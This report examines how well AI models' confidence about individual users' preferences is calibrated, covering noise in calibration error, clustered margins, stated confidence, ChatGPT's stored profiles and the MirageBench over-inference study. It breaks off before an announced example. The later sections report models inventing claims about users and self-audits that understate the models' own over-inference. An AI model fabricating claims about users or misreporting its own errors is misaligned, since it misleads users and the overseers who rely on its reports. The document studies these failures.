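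The 3B model was right less often than a coin toss, but its ROC area was 0.61. This is possible because the ROC area doesn't depend on the cutoff between "like" and "dislike". The model tended to give liked comments somewhat higher probabilities than disliked ones, but it probably put too many liked comments below 50% and so predicted too many dislikes.

The 8B model was more accurate than the 3B model but worse calibrated. Weighting the table's average confidence for right and wrong predictions by accuracy gives an overall average of 65.6% for the 3B model and 73.6% for the 8B model. Confidence rose by 8.0 points and accuracy by only 4.5, so the gap between them widened from 16.5 to 20.0 points. The extra confidence did little to distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. The 8B model was only three points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, and its ROC area was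 lower than the 3B model's.

Apart from rounding, these average gaps equal the two ECE values. That happens only if the errors in practically all bins have the same sign, so both models were overconfident at nearly every confidence level they used. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports the same pattern in 10 of 12 tests, though those tests measured confidence that recommended items existed in a shop's catalog. In such cases, ECE adds no information beyond the difference between average confidence and accuracy.

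It is less clear why the larger model was so much more confident. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where larger networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident. In one network, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while log loss on them got worse. This explanation may not apply to the off-the-shelf Ministral models, which, unlike those networks, had not been trained on the task itself. Comparing two models from one family also isn't enough to establish that scale was the cause.

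Longer histories had the opposite effect on the 8B model, raising its accuracy by 24.7 points per 100 earlier reactions and lowering its confidence by 8.7 points. No history was longer than 72 reactions, so over the actual range accuracy rose by about 17 points and confidence fell by about 6. The model was therefore most overconfident about readers with short histories. The comparison is imperfect because only active readers have long histories, and they may be easier to predict. Even predictions based only on a reader's past share of likes, ignoring the comment, gained 19.5 points of accuracy per 100 reactions.

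Fine-tuning on the other readers' reactions changed much more than scale did. The 8B model's accuracy rose from 53.6% to 75.8%, while its average confidence rose by less than two points, to 75.3%. Confidence also became more informative, because it was now 12 points higher for right predictions than for wrong ones and rose with accuracy as histories got longer. The Brier score fell to 32% below the outcome variance, and with so little miscalibration left, almost all of that gap must be resolution. Correcting the probabilities without retraining the model could have fixed the calibration but not added this much resolution.

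The study does not show how much of the gain comes from knowledge of the individual reader. Some comments are popular with nearly everybody, and the study has no baseline that uses each comment's average rating. It also did not test whether accuracy dropped when readers' histories were swapped. Such a drop could partly reflect a difference in topics, because another person's history usually covers other topics. In the news task of Romanova and colleagues, the category labels of the articles in a history, without any of their text, reproduced 86% of the drop from swapping in a random user's history. Swapping in a similar reader's history is a fairer test. In that comparison, the advantage of a user's own history was 3.2 points for users seen in training but 0.65 points for new users, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

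Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached 68.7% accuracy without fine-tuning on this task. It is missing from the table because its interface does not provide the token probabilities needed for the other scores.

### When the calibration error is mostly noise

An ECE of 0.006 is about as good as this test can show. Even a perfectly calibrated system gets a positive ECE, because accuracy in each bin varies by chance and the absolute value turns every deviation into error. The expected size is roughly:

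0.8 × Σ w_k √(q_k(1 − q_k) / n_k)

With 13,759 independent cases spread evenly over five bins between 50% and 100%, this comes to 0.006. So the fine-tuned 8B model can't be distinguished from a perfectly calibrated one, and its lead over the fine-tuned 3B model (0.009) means little. The original 8B model's 0.200 is far more than chance would produce.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias using simulated data with a known calibration error. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of cases produced less bias than bins of equal width. The number of bins is a compromise because errors can cancel out within wide bins, while narrow bins contain too few cases. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) analyzes an estimator that subtracts the expected noise. The number of cases it needs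 grows with the square root of the number of bins.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a proof that no estimator of true calibration error is reliable for every possible predictor, however large the sample. The paper proposes a measure that doesn't use bins. It sorts the cases by predicted probability, multiplies each case's error (outcome minus probability) by the next case's error, and averages the products. If the predictor is calibrated, the positive and negative products cancel out and the average is about zero. A miscalibrated predictor tends to err in the same direction on neighboring cases, because their probabilities are almost the same, so the average is positive. The measure can still miss miscalibration that changes very abruptly from one probability to the next.

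Simulation is probably the easiest safeguard for an ordinary audit. The auditor keeps the system's confidence values and repeatedly draws artificial outcomes as if every value were correct, computing the ECE each time. If the real ECE lies well within the simulated range, the auditor has found no miscalibration. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) uses this kind of resampling and warns against ranking two models by raw ECE, because the expected noise differs between them.

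### Twenty answers from one person

For a single user, chance swamps almost everything. Suppose an assistant guesses 20 of a traveler's choices and gets 15 right. The standard error of its 75% accuracy is:

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 20) = 9.7 percentage points

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 19 points, so the assistant's true accuracy for this traveler could be from 56% to 94%. If its average confidence was 85%, ten points above its measured accuracy, the gap might be due to overconfidence or bad luck. Narrowing the margin to five points would take nearly 290 answers, about four times as many as the longest record in the RTL.lu data.

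The simple margin is also a bit too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which such 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The formula even gives a margin of zero if all 20 guesses are right. The paper recommends either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which stays sensible in small samples. The Wilson interval is 53% to 89% for 15 right guesses out of 20, and 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20.

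ECE is less reliable than accuracy with only 20 guesses. If the guesses fall evenly into the five bins, four to a bin, a perfectly calibrated assistant would have an expected ECE of about 0.16. The off-the-shelf 3B model had almost exactly the same ECE on 13,759 cases, but that model really was overconfident.

When each user has only a few test cases, chance can make a system appear to serve some people much worse than others. In a similar analysis of 323 users with about five test cases each, Romanova and colleagues compared accuracy with a user's own history to accuracy with a stranger's. A tenth of the users accounted for 51% of the total difference. But the concentration was nearly the same in simulated data where the true effect was identical for everyone (0.758, against 0.761 in the real data, on a scale where 0 means equal shares).

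### Pooling users without pretending they are independent

The usual solution is to pool cases. The 13,759 RTL.lu cases are enough for a good overall reliability diagram, but pooling can hide errors that cancel out across groups.

Partial pooling is a compromise between one figure for everybody and a separate figure for each person. *A Bayesian Programming Approach to Car-following Model Calibration and Validation* (2023) explains it for drivers who each have little data. Every driver has their own estimate, but all the estimates come from a shared distribution. Suppose the assistant's accuracy averages 80% across travelers and its true value typically differs by five points from one traveler to the next. If the assistant guesses right 15 times out of 20 for one traveler, its estimated accuracy for that traveler is about 79%, because 20 answers carry only about a fifth of the weight. With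 500 answers at 75%, the estimate would be close to 75%. The method gives more stable figures for most people, but it makes an unusual traveler look ordinary until the record is long.

Pooled answers still come from people, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If a model misreads somebody's sense of humor, it may get all of that reader's reactions to jokes wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error for data of this kind. With s for the score of one answer and s̄ for the average score, it is in essence:

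SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over users ( Σ over that user's answers (s − s̄) )² )

A clustered standard error sums each user's deviations before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction make it larger. In a reading test where several questions shared a passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times as large as one that treated the questions as independent.

The RTL.lu study reports no margins of error. If all its cases were independent, the margin on the fine-tuned 8B model's 75.8% accuracy would be 0.7 points. In the worst case, where each reader's predictions are all right or all wrong, the test would contain only 783 independent answers, one per reader, and the margin would be about three points. The benefit of fine-tuning holds under either assumption. The 4.5-point accuracy gain from 3B to 8B is less certain, and a fair test would compare the two models case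 by case, since they made predictions for the same readers.

ECE and the ROC area have no such simple formula, but resampling works for both. The auditor draws users at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test, keeps all the answers of each user drawn, and computes the score again. *Not All Is Lost* (2026) does this 10,000 times for its recommendation scores and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Drawing single answers instead would treat 18 reactions from one reader as coming from 18 people. Resampling shows how much a score varies, but it doesn't remove the upward bias in ECE.

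Items can cause the same problem as users. If hundreds of readers react to one comment and the model misunderstands it, that one misunderstanding causes hundreds of errors. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) handles this kind of data, such as film ratings, by resampling users and items separately and keeping the ratings that the sampled users gave the sampled items. The resulting margins of error are somewhat too wide, but resampling individual ratings can make them far too narrow.

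## Asking a language model how sure it is about a user's choice

The Luxembourg study took its confidence values from token probabilities, which some companies don't provide for their models. An auditor of such a model has to rely on its written output, so the obvious approach is to ask the model how sure it is. Researchers call the answer verbalized confidence, whether it is a number or a phrase.

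### Four ways to ask

The most common method is to ask the model which flight it expects the traveler to take and how confident it is, on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 100. This takes a single call to the model, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that it works on almost any task. But the number changes with the wording of the request. When the number is inaccurate, the model may have no internal sign of its uncertainty, or it may have one and express it badly.

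The confidence scores that models state also bunch together. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, cite earlier work in which GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 to half of all examples across 12 datasets, which leaves little room to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) treats a stated score as one noisy observation, which seems about right. An auditor can at least settle on the wording of the question before looking at any outcomes, then repeat the test with other wordings. When *Calibration Is Not Enough* varied the wording, larger models gave more stable answers.

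Models are also overconfident in their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented answers to factual questions as either the assistant's or the user's, and the models were consistently more confident in the assistant's. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user and as high as 60% when it came from the assistant. To use this method for preferences, the auditor would have to attribute the guess to a third person, such as a travel agent, because "I'd take Flight 1" would be a statement of what the user wants if it appeared to come from the user.

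Studies disagree on whether stated numbers are better than token probabilities. The analysis of self-reported confidence cites a 2023 study in which stated numbers did better for models trained to follow instructions, while *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2024 study that found the opposite. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16 to 0.27 across four models, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for token probabilities. But the token probabilities had already gone through a separate calibration step, so the comparison isn't even.

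A model can also choose a word from a short list, such as "not sure", "sure" and "very sure". This avoids suggesting more precision than the model has, but the auditor still has to turn the words into probabilities. The list can include a way to decline, although models may not use it. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) posed preference questions that had no determinate answer. The models answered anyway, filling the gaps in predictable ways, such as completing a partial list of preferences in alphabetical order. An explicit "uncertain" option prevented this in only some settings.

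The third approach is to ask for the guess many times and count the answers. If a model picks Flight 1 in 12 of 15 separate runs, its confidence in Flight 1 is 80%. The model doesn't have to state its own confidence. *EviRank* (2026) points out that a language model can rank the same items differently from one run to the next, even with the same user history, so there is variation to count. However, the method requires 15 calls, and agreement between runs shows only that the guess is stable. A model that always relies on the same stereotype about yoga teachers will make the same guess in all 15 runs. The variation between runs also doesn't measure how much the traveler wavers.

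The fourth approach avoids absolute levels. Shrivastava and colleagues show a model two questions with its own answers and ask which one it is more confident of having answered correctly. Each question meets several others chosen at random, and a rating method of the kind used for chess players turns the wins and losses into scores. In one such method, the Bradley–Terry model, the scores s satisfy:

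P(guess i beats guess j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

Suppose an assistant guesses which seat and meal a traveler prefers, and the seat guess scores 3 while the meal guess scores 1. When asked which guess it is surer of, the assistant should pick the seat guess 75% of the time. Both guesses could still be poor, so 75% isn't the probability that the seat guess is right. Comparisons can help separate right guesses from wrong ones, but turning the scores into probabilities still requires data on whether the guesses were right.

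Shrivastava and colleagues tested this on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions with five models from 2023 and 2024. They scored each model by its accuracy on the answers left after dropping the least confident ones, averaged over all cutoffs. On average, comparisons scored 3.5 points higher than a single stated number and 1.7 points higher than repeated sampling. The gain over a single number was largest for Llama 3.1 405B (6.1 points) and smallest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.1 points). Repeated sampling tended to do better on commonsense questions, which are probably closer to guessing what somebody wants than questions about physics or law are. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step before comparing made the results slightly worse.

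During a conversation, it may be more useful to ask the model whether the user has said enough. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) found that a probe that does this using token probabilities did better than the usual methods but still left much of the problem unsolved. The study's tasks did not involve preferences, but the question suits a new traveler, because most of the uncertainty about them comes from missing evidence.

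### The first direct test

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) was the first paper to directly test a model's stated confidence in its guesses about individual people. The researchers gave a model a persona, with details such as age, education, religion and country, and two possible answers to a question. The model had to pick the answer this person would choose and rate its certainty from 1 to 100. The models were GPT-4 (listed in the appendix as a May 2024 version of GPT-4o), GPT-3.5, Cohere's Command R+ and Meta's Llama 3 70B, all now several generations old.

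Only one of the four datasets, PRISM, measures preferences in the ordinary sense. It contains people's own ratings of chatbot answers, and the study left out pairs with nearly equal ratings. OpinionQA contains Americans' answers to opinion surveys, so it measures attitudes. In the other two datasets, the model had to identify which of two texts a person had written. The texts were essays about news articles in Empathetic Conversations and replies in Personal Reddit.

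The prompt defined certainty by the evidence in the persona, with 1 to 20 meaning minimal evidence and 81 to 100 meaning direct and explicit evidence. Because a certainty of 80 did not mean an 80% chance of being right, the study tests discrimination more than calibration. Random guessing between the two options would be right half the time. GPT-4 was right in 64% of the PRISM cases in its lowest certainty group (about 40 and below) and 94% of those in its highest (about 90 and above).

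Dong and colleagues counted a guess as high-certainty if its certainty score was 80 or higher. The table shows the results for the two larger datasets. The last column, calculated from the study's counts, gives the ROC area a model would get if its only confidence levels were "high" and "low".

| Model | Dataset | Guesses at high certainty | Accuracy at high certainty | Accuracy of the rest | ROC area of the split |
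|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | PRISM | 12% | 90.8% | 70.3% | 0.55 |
| Command R+ | PRISM | 15% | 89.3% | 69.0% | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 70B | PRISM | 76% | 75.3% | 62.5% | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 | PRISM | 77% | 67.3% | 59.9% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | OpinionQA | 16% | 80.4% | 60.2% | 0.56 |
| Command R+ | OpinionQA | 0.1% | 2 of 2 | 61.6% | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B | OpinionQA | 45% | 70.6% | 56.6% | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 | OpinionQA | 97% | 56.8% | 57.8% | 0.50 |

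On PRISM, GPT-4 reported high certainty for only about one guess in eight. It was right in 108 of those 120 cases (the study reports 90.8%, though these counts give 90.0%), compared with 70.3% accuracy on the other 871. GPT-3.5 reported high certainty for nearly every OpinionQA guess and was no more accurate on those than on the rest, so its ratings gave almost no information about which guesses were right.

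Dong and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 70B was much worse than GPT-4 at judging its own certainty. The table doesn't really support this, because the certainty threshold of 80 selected 12% of GPT-4's PRISM guesses and 76% of Llama's. A model that rarely goes above 80 will usually look better above that threshold than one that often does. The threshold separated right guesses from wrong ones about equally well for both models. A fairer test would compare the 12% of guesses each model was most certain about.

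On Personal Reddit, GPT-4 gave high certainty to 46% of its guesses, but these were no more accurate than the rest (about 94% compared with 95%). On Empathetic Conversations, where its accuracy was 59%, it gave high certainty to only 4 of 506 guesses. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 is less certain on harder tasks. That holds at these extremes of accuracy, but GPT-4 was highly certain more often on OpinionQA than on PRISM, even though it was nine percentage points less accurate on OpinionQA.

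The study also gave the task to 30 Americans, who read personas and guessed the answers to 300 OpinionQA cases. Three people judged each case, and their majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. GPT-4 was right on 79.2% of its 48 high-certainty cases, and the human majority on 71.4% of its 42. That difference could easily be chance, since its 95% margin of error is about 18 points. Individual judges were right 59.6% of the time overall and 64.4% of the time when highly certain. People don't seem to learn much about a stranger's opinions from a list of demographic facts either.

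### Knowledge of the person or an easy question

A model may give a high certainty rating because the persona shows what this person wants, or because one answer is so much better that almost anybody would choose it. For example, an assistant could be 95% sure that a traveler prefers the cheaper, nonstop flight without any information about the traveler.

The second explanation accounts for much of the result on PRISM. A model that saw no persona was right 68.5% of the time, and adding the persona raised this to 72.8%. (The study attributes both figures to Command R+, but the second matches the study's result for GPT-4.) On OpinionQA, where neither answer is better in itself, accuracy was 57.5% without the persona and 63.5% with it.

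Dong and colleagues also removed parts of the persona to see whether GPT-4's certainty fell. The preprint and the published version used different single facts and got very different results.

| Persona given to GPT-4 | Version | PRISM guesses right at high certainty | OpinionQA guesses right at high certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | both | 108 of 120 | 385 of 480 |
| Location, education and ethnicity | both | 104 of 115 | 199 of 239 |
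| Religion only | preprint | 81 of 92 | 4 of 10 |
| Location only | published | none | none |
| Ethnicity only | published | none | 16 of 21 |
| Education only | published | none | 25 of 26 |

The preprint used religion as the least important feature. Given only a person's religion, GPT-4 was still highly certain about 92 PRISM cases and right in 88% of them. Someone's religion rarely reveals which of two chatbot answers they will like, so the certainty probably came from the answers. The preprint also attributes the result to one answer often being clearly better. On OpinionQA, GPT-4 was highly certain in only 10 cases, as one would expect if it lacked useful evidence about the person and no answer was clearly better.

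The published version suggests instead that GPT-4's certainty did depend on the persona, because the model was never highly certain on PRISM when given only a location, an ethnicity or an education level. But its accuracy also dropped to about 60%, well below the 68.5% reported with no persona. It is odd that adding one fact about a person would lower accuracy so much. The fact may have misled the model, or something else may have differed between the runs. The published appendix still describes the change in certainty on PRISM as minimal, which fits the preprint's numbers but not the new ones. The prompt also tells the model to base its certainty on the evidence in the persona, so a model that follows this instruction will report less certainty when the persona is short, even if its guesses are just as good.

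So the study doesn't show what GPT-4's certainty was based on. A clearer test would run every case three times, with the real persona, with no persona and with somebody else's. If certainty stays at 85 each time, it comes from the options. If certainty and accuracy both fall when the persona is missing or wrong, the model is using the information about the person.

A model that is confident because the question is easy will be right about most bookings, but not for the traveler who wants the long layover. An and colleagues propose that assistants give the source of a guess rather than a figure like 72%. An assistant could say that the user accepted the same suggestion on the last three workdays, or that the suggestion is based mostly on other users' habits. Nobody has shown that a language model would describe its sources accurately, but a user could at least check the claim about the last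 three workdays.

### Confidence that hardly moved

GPT-4 and Command R+ at least gave fewer high ratings on the hardest dataset. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a 2026 audit, found much less adjustment in newer models. It tested Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on catalogs of films, toys sold on Amazon and businesses listed on Yelp. Each model received the 30 most recent choices of each of about 300 users per catalog, recommended ten items to each user and stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

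A recommendation counted as a hit if the item existed in the catalog. The audit did not measure whether the user liked it, so the results are only indirect evidence about preferences. Across the twelve combinations of model and catalog, mean confidence stayed between 67 and 86, while the hit rate ranged from 39.0% to 99.4%. Each model's mean confidence was roughly the same across catalogs, at about 85 for Mistral Large and 73 for Claude. All four models were underconfident about the films they recommended, nearly all of which existed in the catalog, and overconfident about toys by 24 to 43 points.

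In a human check, the automated judge was wrong about whether an item existed for about a fifth of the toys. But its errors largely canceled out and are far too small to explain a 60-point range in hit rates.

Confidence also did little to identify bad recommendations. Discarding the least confident ones lowered the share of nonexistent items by 1.65 points at best, and in 18 of 48 tests the remaining list was slightly worse than the original. Confidence didn't fall for users with less common tastes either. Mistral's hit rate on toys was 52% for users who next bought a popular item and 28% for those who next bought an obscure one, but its confidence was almost the same for both groups.

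The audit's explanation is that the models were answering a different question. A model asked how confident it is in a toy may rate how well the toy suits the user, which has little to do with whether the shop stocks it. In a test on Yelp that fits this explanation, a new prompt that referred to the catalog raised Llama's mean confidence from 75 to 86 but lowered Claude's from 67 to 53, although the hit rate rose for both.

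If the models were rating taste, their numbers might be well calibrated for it, but the audit has no data on that. The practical lesson is that a question about preferences should name the event being predicted. The answer to "How likely is it that this traveler will choose Flight 2 from these three?" can be checked against the booking. "How confident are you in this recommendation?" could refer to the price, the traveler's taste or whether the flight exists. The certainty scale in the study by Dong and colleagues has a milder form of this problem, since it covers evidence rather than the chance of being right.

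Tests of stated confidence about real people's preferences are still rare for current models. Schwager and colleagues used real likes and dislikes but took confidence from token probabilities, as did *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), which built digital twins of individual survey workers. The twins' answers were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale in the 1,933 cases where their confidence was above 75%. Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate answers that models had personalized for them, and 54.6% of those answers were no better than generic ones. Every language model that judged the same answers rated them higher than the users did. The models rated quality and gave no probabilities, so this is only indirect evidence of overconfidence about what users want. The 2024 study therefore remains the closest direct test, though its numbers may not hold for models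 several generations newer.

### Scoring a "probably"

In conversation, assistants mostly express doubt in words, so an audit that covers only numbers would miss most of the doubt users see. In an earlier version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI asked for conversational language and no percentages unless someone requested them, according to the text in *SpecEval* (2025).

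A hedge can be scored by comparing how often it turns out right with the probability readers take it to mean. Suppose an assistant has written "you would probably prefer" 200 times, and the user did prefer that option 130 times. The phrase was right 65% of the time, with a margin of error of about 7 points. If separate readers who haven't seen these outcomes take "probably" to mean 75% on average, the assistant is overconfident by 10 points when it uses the word. Counting each "probably" as 75% instead of 65% raises the assistant's Brier score by 0.01, the square of that gap.

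The percentage that readers take a phrase to mean must be measured separately from the outcomes. If an auditor decided that "probably" means 65% because guesses with that word were right 65% of the time, every phrase would be calibrated by definition. Testing discrimination is simpler because the phrases don't need percentages. Guesses with "almost certainly" should be right more often than guesses with "probably", which should be right more often than guesses with "possibly".

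The audit should also cover guesses stated without a hedge, since readers are likely to take them as nearly certain. These guesses may be the larger problem. In the study by Dey and colleagues, human judges wanted a question, a check or a hedge in 82% of the cases where an invented user's preference had become doubtful. The eight models picked a suitable reply from a list about 82% of the time, but wrote one themselves only 37% of the time. In many replies, the model also asked a question or hedged but still acted on the old preference. A model's written reply can therefore leave out doubt that the same model expresses when asked in a different way.

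Even a well-chosen phrase helps only if people read it correctly. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with 301 Americans, using answers that GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o gave to factual questions. Participants saw each answer with the model's explanation but not its confidence, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. With the models' normal explanations, they overestimated how reliable the answers were. They were also bad at spotting wrong answers. Their estimates had an ROC area of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own token-based confidence, so some of the models' information about likely mistakes did not reach readers.

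In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants' confidence rose with the certainty of the phrase and with the length of the explanation, but longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An assistant that supports its guess with a paragraph about the traveler's past trips may similarly gain trust whether or not the guess is good.

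Steyvers and colleagues then matched the phrases to the models' confidence. The reader should see "not sure" when confidence is below one cutoff, "sure" when it is above a second, higher one, and "somewhat sure" in between. They tested this rule without running a new experiment, by keeping only the existing responses whose phrase fit it. In that subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than with the normal explanations. But the rule depends on the model's confidence, and the audited recommenders' confidence barely changed from one catalog to the next, so the rule would have produced the same phrase for nearly everything.

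People may read hedges about their own preferences differently from hedges about facts. Few participants knew the answers to the factual questions, but a traveler usually knows whether they like aisle seats and can ignore a confident mistake. A hedge matters more when the user can't easily check the guess, as with a restaurant they have never tried, or when the assistant books without showing them the alternatives.

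## Checking what an assistant claims to know in its stored user profile

Many assistants save notes about their users for later conversations, and a guess can lose a hedge such as "probably" when the assistant saves it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for "bands like Nirvana". ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana". That is probably true, but the user could have been choosing music for a friend's party, and in later conversations ChatGPT may have only the note.

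Treating such a note as a fact makes later guesses overconfident. Suppose there is a 60% chance that this user likes Nirvana, and that 90% of Nirvana fans would enjoy a certain concert, compared with 30% of other people. The chance that the user would enjoy the concert is then:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66%

An assistant that treats the note as certain would say 90%, which is 24 points too high, even though its estimate for Nirvana fans is correct.

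Dash and colleagues collected 2,050 saved notes from 65 ChatGPT users and had GPT-4o compare each with the user's earlier messages and notes. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the low ratings may be too harsh, because GPT-4o didn't have access to files that users had uploaded.

A bad note in a user's profile can make answers worse for a long time. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella used GPT-5 to label 12,112 notes from 766 users and found signs that the user had asked for the note in only 0.6% of cases. A detail mentioned while asking for dinner ideas can affect a later answer about work or money. Deleting the original chat doesn't necessarily delete the note, so a guess can remain after the evidence for it is gone.

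### A confidence tag that was always "high"

ChatGPT has also kept a second kind of memory, a profile compiled from past chats. Security researcher Johann Rehberger described his in *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a 2025 post on the blog Embrace The Red. His profile had 15 entries on how he liked answers to look, 8 on past topics and 14 on his life and work. Entries carried a confidence tag, which he found was always set to high. ChatGPT gave the same tag to his first name and to the inference that he approached problems analytically.

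A tag that never varies can't separate good guesses from bad ones. Any rule based on it, such as "check everything below high", selects either all the entries or none. If one entry said a traveler prefers the aisle and another said the window, the tag wouldn't show which to trust more. The flight assistant that gave every guess 80% confidence was at least calibrated. Nobody can check whether ChatGPT's tag was calibrated without knowing what percentage "high" stood for.

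More charitably, ChatGPT may have discarded every guess rated below "high" before storing the rest. Its confidence ratings would then have been useful for choosing what to store, but they still couldn't be used to rank the stored entries.

The evidence that ChatGPT tags every entry "high" is thin. The entries in the post come from Rehberger's main account, and two of the three parts of the profile were empty in a second account that he had used less. He also warns that ChatGPT may have invented some details. The post doesn't count wrong entries, so it shows a lack of discrimination but not overconfidence, since "high" would be a fair description if every entry was right.

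In June 2026 OpenAI began to introduce a new version of the system, described in its *Dreaming*, in which a background process combines many conversations and updates the result over time. For example, "Going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore" after the trip. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, this produces a prose profile divided into subjects such as work and travel. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT's score for following users' preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and its score for recalling facts rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 82.8%.

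These tests reward ChatGPT for using what it knows about the user, such as suggesting vegetarian meals to someone who has said they are vegetarian. They don't show how often its inferred preferences are right. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor its help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, mentions a confidence tag, so it's unclear whether the tag still exists. The help page says that the summary users can read and correct may leave details out. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* adds that people can easily spot a wrong fact they stated themselves, but a wrong assumption is much harder to see.

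### What models add to three facts

To test a stored profile from outside, researchers need to know exactly what the user revealed. MirageBench, published by Sun and colleagues in August 2026, uses invented users for this reason. It has 150 personas, each with a profile of 15 attributes, but the assistant sees only three short statements per persona. In one case, these are that the user works as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend and has a cat that knocked over his coffee.

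The assistant then gets six requests: write a dating profile, plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city, write a letter of recommendation, choose a $100 birthday gift, describe the user's home and say what stresses the user most. Twelve models produced answers containing 143,616 claims about the users. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged each claim against the three statements and put it in one of four classes:

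- **Grounded:** the claim repeats what the user said, such as that he enjoys rock climbing.
- **Reasonable:** it takes one common-sense step, as when a user who is still watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl.
- **Stereotype:** it relies on a group, as when a software engineer must have a modern, functional apartment.
- **Fabricated:** nothing supports it, such as the claim that the climber is looking for a partner who shares his passion for adventure.

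Sun and colleagues call the last two classes over-inference. On average, 41.6% of claims were over-inferred, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3 8B, a small open model. About three-quarters of the over-inferred claims were fabrications, and the rest were stereotyping. Only 26% of all claims were grounded.

A human annotator labeled 400 of the claims the judge had labeled, 100 from each class, without seeing the judge's labels. The two agreed on the class in 89.8% of cases and on whether a claim was over-inference in 95.0%. Most of the disagreements about over-inference were over claims that the judge had accepted and the annotator had not. Weighting the annotator's labels by how common each class was gives an over-inference rate of about 46%, so the judge was probably a little lenient. But there was only one annotator, so it's not clear how much two people would differ.

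The requests explain part of the result. The system prompt told the models to be specific and personalized, and two requests asked what the model thinks the user's home looks like or what it thinks stresses the user. Over-inference was highest for descriptions of the home (57.8%) and lowest for gifts (27.0%), which can be based directly on a stated hobby, such as a chalk bag for a climber. But leaving out the two requests that invite guessing would lower the overall rate only from 42% to 37%. The rate for letters of recommendation was 48.2%, mostly because the models invented achievements, since such a letter is hard to write from three remarks about work and hobbies.

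The benchmark measures whether claims are supported, not whether they are true. It also doesn't test calibration directly, because its classes don't distinguish hedged claims from unhedged ones. For example, the study counts as a stereotype the statement that the engineer's apartment "probably" has a modern design, which would be fair if most engineers' apartments did.

The same models made unsupported claims far less often when asked to list what they could infer from the three statements, mark each item as stated or inferred, and give a reason. The judge faulted only 0.7% to 4.6% of the items. An assistant that builds its user profile this way should therefore store fewer unsupported claims than one that extracts claims about the user from dating profiles and travel plans it has written.

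### Why self-audit misleads between models but helps within one

To test whether a model can catch its own unsupported claims, Sun and colleagues had each model list its claims about the user after every answer and sort them into the four classes. The table compares the over-inference each model reported with what the judge found. The ROC area, calculated separately for each model, is the chance that an answer with above-median over-inference had a higher self-reported rate than one at or below the median.

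| Model | Over-inference reported by the model | Over-inference found by the judge | ROC area within the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 13.0% | 48.7% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.1% | 45.1% | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.0% | 44.6% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40.8% | 45.4% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 35.4% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.2% | 35.1% | 0.74 |
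| Qwen3.6 Plus | 45.4% | 44.5% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | 38.5% | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 49.0% | 37.6% | 0.61 |
| GLM-5.1 | 49.6% | 40.2% | 0.77 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% | 0.81 |

Models that reported less over-inference in their self-audits tended to have more of it, with a rank correlation of −0.60. Qwen3 8B reported the least and had the most of the twelve models. Self-audits were still useful for comparing answers from the same model. The answers in which a model found more fault were usually the ones in which the judge did too, with an ROC area of 0.74 or higher for nine of the twelve models.

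These results are compatible because models differ in how strict they are. The following invented example has two models with two answers each.

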